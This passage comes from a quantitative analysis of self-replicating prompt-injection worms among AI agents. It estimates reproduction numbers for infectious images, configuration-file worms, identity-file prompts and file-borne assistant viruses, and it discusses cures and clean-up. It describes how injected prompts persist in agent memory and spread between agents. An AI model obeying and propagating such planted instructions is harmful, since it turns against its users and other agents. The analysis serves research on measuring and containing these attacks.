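Some outbreaks appeared to fail with less heavily altered versions of the image. Gu and colleagues describe three such cases from the high-diversity chats. In one, the infection share rose very slowly, in another it rose and then suddenly dropped, and in the third it stayed low.

The researchers then measured T and alpha separately in each round. T stayed high in all three cases, so carriers kept retrieving the image and passing it on. But alpha had fallen, as the carriers' output no longer matched the target text exactly, perhaps because the conversations had moved away from the ones the researchers had prepared the image for.

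Much of the output was still harmful. Some agents replaced a few words of the target text, and others added an irrelevant sentence. At round 31, the average similarity between output and target, measured by word overlap on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.83, 0.58 and 0.63 in the three cases. Counting only exact matches therefore understated both the harm and the spread.

Estimating growth from symptoms in such a case can make a growing infection appear to shrink. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the number of carriers is multiplied by 1.5 each round while the share of them showing symptoms is multiplied by 0.6. The number of agents with symptoms is then multiplied by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9, so it shrinks by a tenth each round while the number of carriers grows by half. A researcher who saw only the agents' output would put R0 below 1. Inspecting the albums for the image would avoid the error.

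The failed cases also bear on whether the image can spread without its symptoms. Wu, Zhang and colleagues argue that the symptoms help it spread, because harmful text in an agent's chat record makes the retrieval program more likely to pick the image again. In the failed cases T stayed high without exact matches, which suggests that the symptoms were not necessary. But the chat records still contained text close to the target, which may have been enough to keep retrieval high. A test with harmless output would give a clearer answer.

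### Why growth alone does not give R0

The growth factor covers a single round, while R0 covers a carrier's whole infectious period, so a growth factor of 1.5 does not imply an R0 of 1.5. Converting one into the other requires the generation interval.

Wallinga and Lipsitch (2006), in *How generation intervals shape the relationship between growth rates and reproductive numbers*, derived the general conversion. They worked in continuous time, but *The time-dependent reproduction number for epidemics in heterogeneous populations* also gives a discrete version, which suits chat rounds. Let w(a) be the share of a carrier's infections that happen a rounds after its own infection. If new infections multiply by a growth factor g every round, there were g^a times fewer of them a rounds ago. The agents infected then account for R0 × w(a) × g^(−a) of today's new infections, expressed as a share. Adding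 up these shares over all values of a has to give 1, so

**1/R0 = the sum over a of w(a) × g^(−a)**

If carriers lose the image with a constant probability gamma per round, the sum simplifies to

**R0 = 1 + (g − 1) × D**

where D = 1/gamma, as before. For the same early growth, a longer infectious period therefore means a larger R0. The following table applies this to the pair chats, with a growth factor of 1.3 in every row.

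| Infectious period D | T that produces this growth | R0 | Share of carriers in the long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 rounds | 1.00 | 2.5 | 60% |
| 10 rounds | 0.80 | 4 | 75% |
| 20 rounds | 0.70 | 7 | 86% |
| 100 rounds | 0.62 | 31 | 97% |

These four outbreaks would look the same at the start, but bringing R0 down to 1 would require cutting transmission by 60% in the first row and by 97% in the last.

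Another way to estimate R0, based on the last column, is to measure the share of carriers once it levels off. This works poorly when the share is close to 100%. In a run with 256 agents, harmful output in 127 of the 128 chats would suggest an R0 of 128, but harmful output in 126 would suggest 64. Carriers that don't show symptoms would lower the estimate. Carriers in a heavily infected population also keep receiving fresh copies, so they hold on to the image for longer than a lone carrier would, which would raise it.

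The simple formula also assumes a constant chance of recovery, which doesn't hold for the album. An agent receives at most one image per round, so a copy that enters a full ten-image album stays there for at least ten rounds. No agent can therefore lose the image in the first ten rounds of an outbreak, when researchers would normally measure early growth.

For example, suppose that T = 1 and every carrier stays infectious for exactly 10 rounds. Each carrier infects an average of half an agent per round, so R0 is 5, and the general conversion gives a growth factor of 1.491. If every carrier stays infectious for exactly 20 rounds, R0 doubles to 10, but the growth factor only rises to 1.500. No experiment with a few hundred agents could distinguish these growth factors. If carriers instead had a constant chance of recovery each round, a growth factor of 1.491 would require an R0 above 50, because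 very few could lose the image in any round.

For diseases, the uncertainty is sometimes much smaller. Wallinga and Lipsitch show that for a given growth rate and average generation interval, R0 is highest when all intervals are equally long. This gives an upper bound even when we don't know how the intervals vary. For the 1918 influenza pandemic in US cities, with an average interval of 2.85 days, the bound was 1.77. The simplest epidemic model gave 1.57, and intervals observed in Japanese households gave 1.73. But for hepatitis C, with an average interval of around 20 years, the simplest model gave 2.9 and the bound was 6.8.

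The pair chats are closer to the hepatitis C case. According to a rule of thumb in the same paper, the upper bound is within 5% of the true value if the standard deviation of the intervals is below 46% of the doubling time. If the number of carriers grows by a factor of 1.5 per round, it doubles every 1.7 rounds, so the standard deviation would have to be below 0.8 rounds. With a fixed infectious period of 10 rounds, the standard deviation is 2.9 rounds. The upper bound in that example is about 9, while the true R0 is 5.

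Early records of who infected whom, and when, are biased towards short intervals between infections. *Network structure induced bias in estimates of intrinsic generation times* explains that the conversion from growth to R0 uses the intervals that would occur in a fully susceptible, randomly mixing population, and the intervals observed in an actual outbreak can differ from these. While carriers multiply by 1.5 per round, most of them have caught the image recently, so most new infections come from recent carriers. With T = 1 and long infectious periods, the average observed interval would be 3 rounds, whether carriers kept the image for 20 rounds or 200. Using 3 rounds as D in the simple formula would give an R0 of 2.5, while the true values would be about 10 and 100.

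*Are epidemic growth rates more informative than reproduction numbers?* points out that researchers can estimate a growth rate from case counts without assuming anything about generation intervals. The infection curves in *Agent Smith* therefore support a growth factor close to 1.5 per round of this schedule, but not a specific R0, which would require a separate measurement of how long agents keep the image.

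## Measuring how long an agent stays infectious

An agent can stop being infectious in four ways. The prompt can drop out of the agent's memory. The agent can keep the prompt but stop reproducing it. Somebody can clean the agent, for example by restoring an older version of its files. Or another agent can pass it a cure.

If each of these has a small, constant chance per time step, the chances roughly add up to gamma. In an invented example, a carrier has a 2% chance per step of losing the copy from memory, a 3% chance of ceasing to reproduce it and a 5% chance of being cleaned, so gamma is about 10% and D is about 10 steps. A researcher who measured only the loss from memory would put D at 50 steps and overestimate R0 fivefold.

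No published test covers all four.

| How infectiousness ends | Measured or observed | Assumed |
|---|---|---|
| The copy drops out of memory | Zhang and colleagues, over five restarts; Gu and colleagues, only through the effect of album length on spread | Gu and colleagues' equations use a constant chance per round |
| The agent stops passing it on | *Mind Viruses*, in the first session after infection | Zhang and colleagues' spread model has carriers infect others at a constant rate until they recover |
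| Somebody cleans the agent | No measurement | Zhang and colleagues use two invented clean-up rates |
| A cure spreads | *Mind Viruses* observed cures but gives no rate | |

### A copy in an image album

In the pair chats of *Agent Smith*, a copy stays in an album with room for B images until B more have arrived. An agent receives an image in half of the rounds, so this takes 2B rounds on average. During that time the carrier asks questions B times on average, and each time it passes on the image with probability T. This gives

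**R0 = T × B**

This formula follows from Gu and colleagues' chat rules, though they do not derive it. For a perfect image (T = 1), R0 is 10 with the default ten-image album and 2 with a two-image album. The shorter album also makes early extinction much more likely. With a two-image album, a lone carrier has a one-in-four chance of answering in both of the next two rounds and losing the image before passing it on. With a ten-image album, the chance of losing it this way is about one in a thousand.

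The researchers tested five album lengths with 256 agents, four versions of the image and the more varied kind of chat. The last two columns of the table below give their results. R0 and the growth factor are calculations for T = 1, using the general conversion between the two.

| Album length | R0 | Early growth factor per round | Current infection share at round 16 | Average round when this share first reached 90% |
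|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1.31 | 44–56% | 23.0–23.8 |
| 4 | 4 | 1.46 | 72–80% | 18.2–19.0 |
| 6 | 6 | 1.49 | 86–90% | 16.2–18.0 |
| 8 | 8 | 1.50 | 86–90% | 16.4–18.0 |
| 10 | 10 | 1.50 | 78–90% | 16.6–18.4 |

As the album grows beyond six images, R0 keeps rising but the growth factor hardly changes, because it is already close to the cap of 1.5 that the chat schedule imposes. For one version of the infectious image, the share of agents infected at round 16 was lower with ten images in the album (78%) than with six (88%). Gu and colleagues attribute such dips to the larger number of harmless images competing for retrieval. A longer album can therefore raise D while lowering T. If T fell from 1 to 0.9 as the album grew from six images to ten, R0 would rise from 6 to 9 while the growth factor fell from 1.49 to 1.45.

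The researchers also lengthened the agents' text record from 3 chats to 15, which made little difference to the spread. The infectious image is stored in the album, so a longer text record does not keep the image there any longer.

### Why the two-image album did not stop at half

In the SIS model with R0 = 2 and a constant recovery probability, the share of carriers settles at 50%. The two-image results at round 16 don't confirm this prediction, even though the current infection share was between 44% and 56%, because the outbreak was still growing. The share passed 90% about seven rounds later.

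The prediction fails because carriers can receive the image again before the old copy has left the album. Each new copy enters as the newest image, so the time to recovery starts over. An agent with a two-image album recovers only after receiving two clean images in a row. This happens quickly early in an outbreak, when almost every image is clean. Once 90% of agents carry a perfect image, only about 1% of pairs of incoming images are both clean.

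The long-run share of carriers follows from the same reasoning. An agent is clean only if the last B images it received were all clean. Each image is infectious with probability T × c, where c is the share of carriers, so

**c = 1 − (1 − T × c)^B**

When c is small, the right-hand side is close to T × B × c, so an infection can sustain itself only if T × B is greater than 1, the usual threshold of R0 = 1. Above the threshold, however, the long-run share is much higher than in the SIS model. The table below compares the two for a two-image album.

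| T | R0 | Long-run share, constant recovery | Long-run share, album as a queue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 2.0 | 50% | 100% |
| 0.9 | 1.8 | 44% | 99% |
| 0.8 | 1.6 | 38% | 94% |
| 0.6 | 1.2 | 17% | 56% |

The queue calculation also gets the timing about right. Starting from 50% carriers at round 16, it gives a current infection share above 90% by round 22 if T = 1 and by round 24 if T = 0.95. The measured averages were between rounds 23.0 and 23.8.

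This derivation assumes that a second copy of the image takes up its own place in the album, which fits the paper's description of a simple first-in, first-out queue. If the software ignored images that an agent already had, the long-run share for T = 0.9 would be 89% instead of 99%, which is still twice the share expected with constant recovery.

The long-run share is therefore a poor guide to R0 unless the researcher knows how the memory works. Applying the SIS formula 1 − 1/R0 to a share of 90% would give an R0 of 10, although R0 in the two-image runs was at most 2. The error can also vary between systems with the same R0. A ten-image album with T = 0.2 also has an R0 of 2, but its long-run share would be 84%.

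A defender can therefore slow the outbreak by shortening the album, but this won't necessarily stop it. A two-image album stops the image from spreading only if T is at most 1/2, and a ten-image album only if T is at most 1/10. Gu and colleagues did not test a one-image album, which would bring R0 down to 1 even for a perfect image but leave the agent with almost no visual memory.

### A copy in a configuration file

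Many newer agents keep their instructions in files with no fixed length, so new material doesn't push out the old. Zhang and colleagues tested how long a copy lasts in the main configuration file of an OpenClaw agent. They ran ten trials for each of nine combinations of attack route and payload, and restarted the infected agent five times in every trial. All 90 copies were still in the file after the fifth restart.

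The true chance of loss could be above zero even though all 90 copies survived. If the chance of losing a copy within five restarts were 3.3%, all 90 would still survive about one time in 20, so the upper limit on that chance is about 3.3% at 95% confidence. If the chance is the same at every restart, the 450 restarts give an upper limit of about 0.7% per restart, which corresponds to an average stay in the file of at least about 150 restarts.

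This limit applies only to agents that nobody is trying to clean. Converting restarts into days also requires knowing how often operators restart their agents. Zhang and colleagues presumably ran the test on their default model, Minimax-M2.5, since they name no other. It was the most compliant of their five models.

A copy in the file also doesn't guarantee that the agent acts on it. After a restart, agents carried out the payload 78–90% of the time, depending on the attack route. The researchers did not check again after each restart whether the agent passed the prompt on, so they measured how long the copy lasted but not how long the agent stayed infectious.

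Some models remove the copy themselves. In *Mind Viruses*, Claude Sonnet 4.6 started with a self-replicating prompt in its identity file, which the software loads into the model's instructions. It refused to follow the prompt, deleted it and warned the other agent. D is close to zero for such a model. Zhang and colleagues' conclusion that agents never correct the infection themselves therefore cannot apply to all models.

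The software around the model can also shorten D. OpenClaw has an optional sandbox, a temporary container that holds any files the agent changes and discards them when the session ends. In Zhang and colleagues' tests with the sandbox on, no copy reached the permanent configuration file and no attack succeeded. The sandbox limits D to the current session. In principle, an agent could still infect others during a long session with many contacts, because the prompt stays in the model's context until the session ends.

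### Carriers that stop passing the prompt on

*Mind Viruses* measured how often a carrier fails to pass on a prompt that it still has. Each agent had its own workspace, with an empty memory file and an identity file. An infected agent met a clean one for a single session of text messages. A language model then judged whether the clean agent's files contained the prompt's content and instructions likely to make the agent spread it. For prompts that demanded an action, such as creating a text file or running an installation script, the agent also had to have performed the action.

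The newly infected agents then met clean agents at the next hop. Most of these experiments used Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5. The results below are for the action prompts.

| Where the carrier kept the prompt | Share of infected agents | Other agent became infected | Carrier failed to pass it on | Other agent did not adopt it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identity file, placed there by the researchers | First agent only | 61% | 1% | 38% |
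| Identity file | 88% | 55% | 23% | 22% |
| Another file in the workspace | 12% | 17% | 68% | 14% |

Carriers with the prompt in their identity file were about three times as infectious as those that kept it elsewhere, mostly because they tried to pass it on more often. They tried in 77% of meetings and succeeded in 71% of those attempts. The other carriers tried in about 32% of meetings and succeeded in just over half of those attempts. An agent reads its identity file every time it wakes up, but it may never open an ordinary file or may ignore the instructions in it.

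These failures could lower either T or D. If a silent carrier is as likely as before to raise the subject in its next session, the failure lowers T. If it has dropped the subject for good, its infectious period has ended, which lowers D. The experiment can't distinguish between these cases, because each carrier's meetings ran in parallel from the same starting point. The 55% and 17% are therefore values of T for the first session after infection. To measure D, researchers would have to run the same carrier through many sessions in sequence, each with a new clean partner.

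Without D, the results only show how many clean agents a carrier would have to meet while infectious for R0 to exceed 1. A carrier with the prompt in its identity file would have to meet at least two, since 2 × 0.55 = 1.1. A carrier with the prompt in another file would have to meet at least six.

A silent carrier may also become infectious again. When the researchers gave agents coding tasks, transmission usually failed because the carrier was occupied with project files from its previous session. The prompt was still in its files, so the agent might have transmitted it in a later session without unfinished work. Counting such an agent as recovered would underestimate D.

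Looking only for the prompt's original message can produce the same error. The study also tested prompts that promoted an ideology, in chains of up to ten hops. In some chains the ideology faded as agents rephrased it, but the altered prompt kept infecting new agents about as often as before. A researcher who checked only for the ideology would have counted these carriers as uninfected.

In a separate experiment, six agents worked on a shared coding project, and the researchers used each agent's final memory file to judge whether the agent was infected. An agent that adopted the idea and dropped it halfway through could count as never infected. Researchers can use this design to count how many agents held the idea at the end, but not to estimate recovery.

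### Files that outlast the carrier

In *Share-Borne AI Virus*, assistants infect each other only through files their users exchange, so an assistant's memory and the files it has written can stop being infectious at different times.

The main version of the attack also depends on an external service run by the attacker. The assistant sends each new file to this service, which inserts a copy of the full prompt, so the assistant only has to remember the attacker's goal and a short instruction to use the service. It stops producing files with new copies if it forgets or ignores the instruction or loses access to the service. Blocking the service would stop every carrier from adding the prompt to new files this way at once, even though their memories would be unchanged, but it would not affect files that already contain the prompt.

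Those files can infect new assistants after the original carrier has recovered, so the number of infections that a carrier causes depends on the life of its files as well as on D:

**R0 = contaminated files written per step × D × reads by clean assistants over each file's lifetime × T**

In this example with invented numbers, an assistant is infectious for five steps and writes one contaminated file per step. Each file stays in circulation for 20 steps, and clean assistants open it 0.1 times per step, or twice in total. If T is 0.5 per read, the five files cause 5 × 2 × 0.5 = 5 infections.

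The true R0 is 5, but a researcher who stopped counting when the assistant recovered would estimate it at 0.5, which suggests that the outbreak will die out. By the time of recovery, the first file would have been in circulation for four steps, the second for three and so on, for a total of ten file-steps. These would lead to one read and 0.5 infections on average.

These files also limit what a memory reset can achieve. If the assistant opens a contaminated file once every ten steps and T is 0.5, it stays clean for only about 20 steps on average after a reset. Resets therefore have to be repeated for as long as the files remain. Removing the files first works better, if somebody can find all the copies, including those in email attachments and backups.

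For agents that share files, a test of recovery should track both how long an agent continues to write contaminated files and how long others continue to open them. A run that ends too early will underestimate both. The standard simulations in *Share-Borne AI Virus* last 10 to 20 time steps, so they can't show the full effect of a document that a company uses for years.

### Cures that spread between agents

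A cure can spread through the same contacts as the infection. In *Mind Viruses*, adding a short warning about self-spreading ideas to the clean agent's identity file made that agent almost completely immune. In many cases the protected agent also persuaded the infected one to remove the prompt from its own identity file. One cured agent added a note advising itself to be sceptical of instructions in its own files.

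The study does not report how often this happened, so it gives no value for the extra recovery. It also does not establish whether a cured agent would cure others. If cured agents do not cure others, the number of cures is limited by how many agents have received the warning from their operators.

*Cowpox*, the defence that Wu, Zhang and colleagues tested in the pair-chat set-up, is designed to spread without such a limit. It introduces a cure sample that agents pass to one another. The sample protects clean agents and helps infected ones recover, so the recovery probability rises as more agents receive it.

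A simplified calculation for the pair chats shows how much gamma depends on timing. It assumes that cured agents are immune and pass on the cure whenever they ask the questions, and that the cure removes the infection immediately. In each round, a carrier then has a probability of v/2 of answering a cured questioner and recovering, where v is the share of cured agents. Gamma therefore rises from near zero towards one half as the cure reaches everyone.

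If the infectious image is perfect and few agents carry it, the number of carriers starts to fall once half of the agents have the cure. Suppose the image and the cure each start with one agent out of 256. If both start in the same round, the share of carriers peaks at about 21%. If the cure starts eight rounds later, the peak is about 77%. The cure is equally effective in both cases, but in the second the number of carriers grows more than twentyfold before the cure starts.

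R0 is the same in both cases too, because almost no agents have the cure at the start. The cure lowers the reproduction number later, as carriers recover sooner and have fewer agents to infect. Researchers who test a spreading cure should report the recovery rate for each round and the share of agents that have the cure. An average gamma for the whole run would be too high for the early rounds and too low for the later ones.

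## Combining success rates and assumed contacts into a reproduction number

Few studies measure transmission, contacts and recovery together. The most common shortcut is to multiply a measured attack success rate by an assumed number of contacts and call the product R0. Zhang and colleagues did this for AgentWorm, an attack on OpenClaw agents that they first presented in March 2026 as ClawWorm. Their success rates are consistent with an R0 from 2 to 84, depending on the assumptions about contacts and timing.

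### What counted as a success

The researchers ran 2,250 trials, 50 for each combination of three attack routes, three payloads and five models. Each trial brought an infected agent into contact with a clean one. A trial succeeded if the clean agent kept a copy of the prompt in its configuration file, ran the payload after a restart, and later included the prompt in its reply to a routine message. The overall success rate was 63%, and the rate for individual models ranged from 40% to 84%.

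Each trial was a meeting between a carrier and a clean agent, so the success rate is closer to T than the rates from the email tests are. But T doesn't require the payload to run. The table shows the difference for the four models in the first version of the paper, which covered 1,800 trials.

| Model | Success on the first attempt | Success within three attempts | Passed the prompt on, whether or not the payload ran |
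|---|---|---|---|
| Minimax-M2.5 | 62% | 84% | 95% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 54% | 78% | 89% |
| GLM-5 | 48% | 56% | 63% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 22% | 40% | 55% |

In 15% of the trials with Kimi-K2.5, the agent spread the prompt without running the payload. These carriers count as failures in the success rate, so it understates T. The gap was much larger in a test of defences. When the researchers blocked the payload's commands, the success rate fell to zero, but 70% of agents still passed the prompt on. The last column is therefore a better estimate of T than the success rate that Zhang and colleagues used.

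Other success rates instead overestimate T. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026), a study of financial agents, also multiplies a number of contacts by a success rate, but takes the rate from tests of whether models follow injected instructions. An agent can follow an instruction without passing it on, so the paper treats these rates as upper reference points for T.

### How retries change the estimate

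Each AgentWorm trial allowed up to three attempts, with up to eight conversational turns per attempt. If a carrier has five peers per cycle, Kimi-K2.5's first-attempt success rate gives 5 × 0.22 = 1.1 new infections per cycle, while its success rate within three attempts gives 2.0.

Both calculations can be correct, but they assume different behaviour. The first assumes five attempts per cycle, one for each peer. The second assumes that the carrier has time for as many as 15 attempts and that its peers keep responding. A researcher who takes the number of contacts from message logs has to check whether a logged contact is one attempt or up to three attempts on the same peer, because multiplying the three-attempt rate by a count of single attempts would count the retries twice.

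We also can't predict the success rate after retries from the first-attempt rate alone. If attempts were independent, GLM-5's 48% first-attempt rate would mean at least one success in three attempts in 86% of cases, but the measured figure was 56%. For Kimi-K2.5, the same calculation gives 53%, but the measured figure was 40%. Agents that resisted once were evidently more likely than average to resist again. This is probably because each model's average combines very different conditions. Within three attempts, one attack route succeeded against GLM-5 in 90% of trials, while the other two each succeeded in 39%.

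### The projection to 40,000 agents

Zhang and colleagues then projected the spread through 40,000 agents, the number of active OpenClaw instances the project had reported. They assumed that in each cycle every carrier interacts with five peers and operators clean 5% of carriers, or 50% in a second scenario. The copies in their restart test never disappeared on their own, so carriers in the projection recover only when operators clean them.

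Only the success rate comes from the trials. The number of peers, five, and the clean-up rates are assumptions, and the length of a cycle in hours is not stated.

The labels on the projected curves range from 2.0 to 4.2, five times the lowest and highest success rates. The first version of the paper calls this product R0 and defines it as the expected number of infections per cycle. But R0 is not a rate over time, as Delamater, Street and colleagues (2019) point out in *Complexity of the Basic Reproduction Number (R0)*. With 5% clean-up, a carrier stays infectious for an average of 20 cycles, but the label includes infections from only one.

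The difference affects how much transmission a defence must prevent. If R0 were 2.0, preventing slightly more than half of all transmissions would stop the spread. But if a carrier causes 2.0 infections in each of 20 cycles, R0 is 40, and preventing half of all transmissions would still leave it at 20.

Multiplying only two numbers can still be valid if the first counts all the handoffs that occur while an agent is infected. Wu and colleagues reduce R0 to such a product when all agents are alike. They didn't calculate R0 from their own tests because they had measured neither contacts nor recovery.

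The first version of the projection had no recovery, and in it the worm saturates the population within roughly five cycles for the most compliant model. This looks too fast for an outbreak that starts with one carrier. With five peers each, carriers can multiply by at most six per cycle, which gives 7,776 after five cycles if every transmission succeeds. Reaching 40,000 that quickly would require more carriers at the start, or new carriers that begin infecting others within the same cycle.

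### Four values from the same data

The current version also gives a ratio, ranging from 21 to 32, for the SIS model. The table compares this ratio with the curve labels and with two other values, calculated from the same data, that do not appear in the paper.

| Value | Calculation | When this would be R0 |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0–4.2 | 5 peers × success rate | A carrier meets five clean peers in total, once each |
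| 21–32 | The paper's SIS ratio | Carriers keep meeting new peers, and new carriers can infect others at once |
| 40–84 | 5 peers × success rate × 20 cycles | Carriers meet five new peers every cycle, and new carriers wait until the next cycle |
| At most 5 | Number of peers | Carriers meet the same five peers in every cycle |

The third row applies the product formula directly, using the success rate as T. It requires each carrier to meet an average of 100 different clean agents while it is infectious. That could be true of an agent in large public channels but seems unlikely for one that works with a small team.

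The second and third rows both assume new peers, so it may seem odd that they differ by a factor of two or more. The paper's SIS ratios and long-run infection shares match this formula:

**SIS ratio = ln(1 + peers × success rate) / −ln(1 − clean-up rate)**

For a success rate of 40%, this gives ln(3)/0.051, or about 21. In both calculations, the number of carriers triples in one cycle before clean-up. In the third row, each existing carrier directly infects two agents. In the second row, infection happens continuously, as in the logistic curve for the pair chats, so about 1.1 infections per carrier per cycle are enough to triple the total.

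Both values are valid under their own timing assumptions. The trials did not measure how soon a newly infected agent starts to infect others, so they can't show which value is closer to reality. The projected infection levels don't help much either, because an R0 of 21 implies that about 95% of agents carry the prompt in the long run, and an R0 of 84 implies about 99%.

*The Failure of R0* warns against ranking diseases by R0 values from different methods. For example, an R0 of 3 for HIV and 4 for swine flu would not show that swine flu is worse if researchers had calculated the two values differently. The same caution applies to comparing 4.2 for one prompt with 21 for another, because the same trial results can produce either figure.

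### When a carrier keeps meeting the same peers

The product formula assumes that almost every contact is with a clean agent. If a carrier always talks to the same five peers, it has fewer left to infect after each success. The first carrier can infect at most five agents, however long it remains infectious.

Later carriers can infect at most four peers, since one of their five is the agent that infected them. *Models of epidemics* gives the same two reasons why repeated contacts slow the spread of a disease: an infected person's contacts include their infector, and each new infection leaves the infector with one fewer susceptible contact. Both effects are strongest when people have few contacts.

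The expected number depends on what happens when a peer resists. Suppose that the carrier gets a new, independent chance in every cycle. With a success rate of 40% and clean-up of 5%, it infects a given peer before recovering with probability

**0.40 / (1 − 0.60 × 0.95) = 93%**

With a success rate of 84%, the probability is 99%. The first carrier then infects 4.7 to 5.0 agents on average, and later carriers infect 3.7 to 4.0. The most and least resistant models now give nearly the same result, because a carrier with 20 cycles to try will infect nearly all of its peers in either case. Reducing the number of peers would limit the spread more than switching to a more resistant model.

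Under the opposite assumption, a peer that resists in the first cycle always resists. The first carrier then infects 5 × 0.40 = 2.0 or 5 × 0.84 = 4.2 agents, the values on the curve labels. Later carriers infect 1.6 to 3.4. In the retry data, second and third attempts sometimes succeeded, but less often than first attempts, which suggests that the truth lies between the two assumptions. Measuring where it lies would require bringing the same pair of agents together over many cycles.

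Carriers can also have contacts in common. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* considers a forum in which every agent reads every post. At a success rate of 10.7%, the lowest in the benchmark it uses, the paper calculates that the reproduction number exceeds 1 once the forum has more than ten agents. With eleven agents, the first carrier's post reaches ten clean readers and infects 1.07 on average. But after one infection, a post by the new carrier reaches only nine clean readers and infects 0.96 on average, so the reproduction number has already fallen below 1. The paper states that its model describes only the early phase of spread, but in such a small forum that phase ends almost immediately.

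*Estimation of reproduction numbers in real time* explains that exponential growth requires the loss of clean agents to be negligible. In a population of 40,000, the loss can remain negligible overall for a long time, even though it matters among each carrier's own contacts from the first infection.

### Whether a value above 1 guarantees an outbreak

Even a correctly calculated R0 above 1 does not guarantee a self-sustaining exponential outbreak, although the first version of the AgentWorm paper says it does. Wu and colleagues say only that a large cascade has a non-zero probability when R0 is above 1, and that repeated contacts and finite capacity can shift this threshold. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* gives one seed only a 14% chance of starting a lasting outbreak at an R0 of 1.07.

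For a count of infections per cycle, the claim can fail for reasons other than chance. Suppose that every agent has two fixed peers and that a peer that resists once always resists. At the overall success rate of 63%, the first carrier infects 2 × 0.63 = 1.26 agents on average, which would be the curve's label. Each later carrier has only one clean peer left, so it infects 0.63 on average. If cleaned agents do not catch the prompt again, the outbreak reaches about 4.4 agents on average, including the first, and then stops.

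A value below 1 can be just as misleading. In the first version, Zhang and colleagues considered agents with one peer per cycle and no recovery, and got a value of 0.645. They noted that the prompt would still eventually reach every agent and explained this as an exception to the usual threshold. A simpler explanation is that 0.645 is not R0. Without recovery the infectious period has no end, so a carrier that keeps meeting new agents infects an unlimited number of them. The paper also describes growth as nearly linear, but the number of carriers would initially multiply by 1.645 per cycle, doubling about every 1.4 cycles.

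A more general objection is that the average number of secondary infections does not necessarily mark the epidemic threshold, as Breban, Vardavas and Blower (2007) found in *Theory versus Data* when they calculated it in a model that tracks individuals. Even a carefully counted average can serve as a threshold only if the contact structure is known.

### Whether clean-up alone can contain the prompt

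The current version of the paper concludes that clean-up alone cannot contain the outbreak. With five peers per cycle, the projection supports this for both clean-up rates tested. Cleaning 5% of carriers per cycle leaves 95–97% of agents infected in the long run, and cleaning 50% leaves 37–58%.

In the same projection, however, with one peer per cycle and 50% clean-up, the SIS ratio is below 1 (0.70 by the formula above) and the infection dies out. It can still spread to other agents first. Wu and colleagues give a formula for the average size of a contained outbreak, which simplifies to 1/(1 − R0) when all agents are alike. By that formula, one seed would reach about three agents on average, including itself.

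Even this result depends on timing. Suppose that 100 carriers each meet one clean peer and infect 63 of them. If operators then clean half of all 163 carriers, about 82 remain and the outbreak shrinks. If they can clean only half of the original 100, because the new carriers were infected too recently, 50 original and 63 new carriers remain, and the outbreak grows to 113. The success rate, the number of peers and the clean-up rate are the same in both cases.

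The order of clean-up and infection matters just as much with five peers. If clean-up reaches new carriers before they have infected anyone, cleaning more than 67% of carriers per cycle would contain the prompt at the lowest success rate. At the highest, it would take more than 81%. If every carrier first gets a full cycle with five new peers, no clean-up rate is high enough, because even cleaning every carrier at the end of that cycle would leave R0 at 2.0 to 4.2.

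So the conclusion holds when clean-up is slow and agents are well connected, but not in general. It depends on whether operators usually find a carrier before it has had enough contacts to replace itself. We can't tell this from a clean-up rate per cycle without knowing how long a cycle lasts.

### Checks for a published R0

The following questions cover the assumptions that change a published figure most:

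- **What is the time unit?** If the figure counts infections per cycle, per day or per message, it becomes R0 only after multiplication by the infectious period in the same unit.
- **Where does the contact number come from?** Message logs are better than an assumption. If the number is assumed, halving and doubling it shows how far the conclusion depends on it.
- **How many attempts does the success rate include?** The contact number should count whole encounters if the rate includes retries, and single attempts if it does not.
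- **What ends the infectious period?** A measured recovery time is much stronger evidence than an assumed clean-up rate. The model should also state whether an agent can recover before its first contact.
- **Are the contacts new or repeated?** With a fixed set of peers, R0 cannot exceed the size of that set, and later carriers have at least one clean peer fewer than the first.

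## Counting who infected whom

An R0 built by multiplication is only as good as its assumptions about contacts, retries and clean-up. A researcher who can see every transmission needs none of these assumptions and can count the infections directly:

1. Log every contact between agents.
2. Check the agents' memories after each time step and record when each one first became infected.
3. Assign each infected agent a source, using the contacts it had just before.
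4. Count the infections assigned to each agent.
5. Average these counts over the agents infected early in the run.

The restriction to early agents matters because the average over a finished outbreak is always below 1, however infectious the prompt is. An outbreak that starts with one carrier and reaches 10 agents contains nine transmissions, or 0.9 per agent. One that reaches 1,000 agents averages 0.999. The last agents to be infected lower the average because they have nobody left to infect.

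In *Non-Markovian dynamics and effective reproduction number in COVID-19*, Dimitriou, D'Alessandro and colleagues (2026) encountered this problem with contact-tracing records from Cyprus. On 28 of the 31 days they studied in the first wave, their direct count was lower than the estimate from a standard epidemic model. The count tracked the epidemic better when they left out the last level of each infection tree, which consisted mostly of people with no recorded onward infections. They also excluded 11,577 of 33,358 cases because nobody could link them to any other case. A simulation of AI agents avoids most of these gaps because the software can log every contact.

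### Assistants linked only by files

*Share-Borne AI Virus* applies the direct method to personal assistants. Each simulated person has one assistant with a private workspace and a memory file, and the prompt can pass between assistants only in files. A preset schedule determines when each user asks their assistant to read, write or edit a file.

The researchers built 36 test settings, half based on workplaces and half on private life, such as planning social gatherings. Each had 3 to 12 assistants and lasted 10 to 20 time steps. Assistants received an average of 1.2 files from others in the least busy settings and 4.6 in the busiest. Each run started with one contaminated file. The researchers ran every setting twice with each of four models, and a language model judged the assistants' memories and the files they wrote.

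The judge distinguished two levels of infection. A goal-infected assistant retains the attacker's goal. A fully infected one also retains enough of the instructions to pass the prompt on. With DeepSeek-V4-Pro, 98% of assistants were goal-infected and 71% were fully infected. With GPT-5.6 Luna, the figures were 38% and 32%. Most of the study's other results count goal infections, so they include some assistants that could not spread the prompt.

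These results also depend on the attacker's external service, which keeps copying errors from building up. The researchers tested a version without the service on one model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, in 30 settings. The first file fully infected at least one assistant in 38% of runs, and the prompt reached a second hop in 30% and a third in 12%. Of all assistants, 21% became fully infected.

Most of the loss came from assistants leaving the prompt out of their files altogether. Assistants at the first hop omitted it from 32% of the files they wrote, and those at the second and third hops from about 65%. The copies they did include were mostly intact. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the service because the researchers did not run this model with the service or the four main models without it.

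### Exposure and conversion

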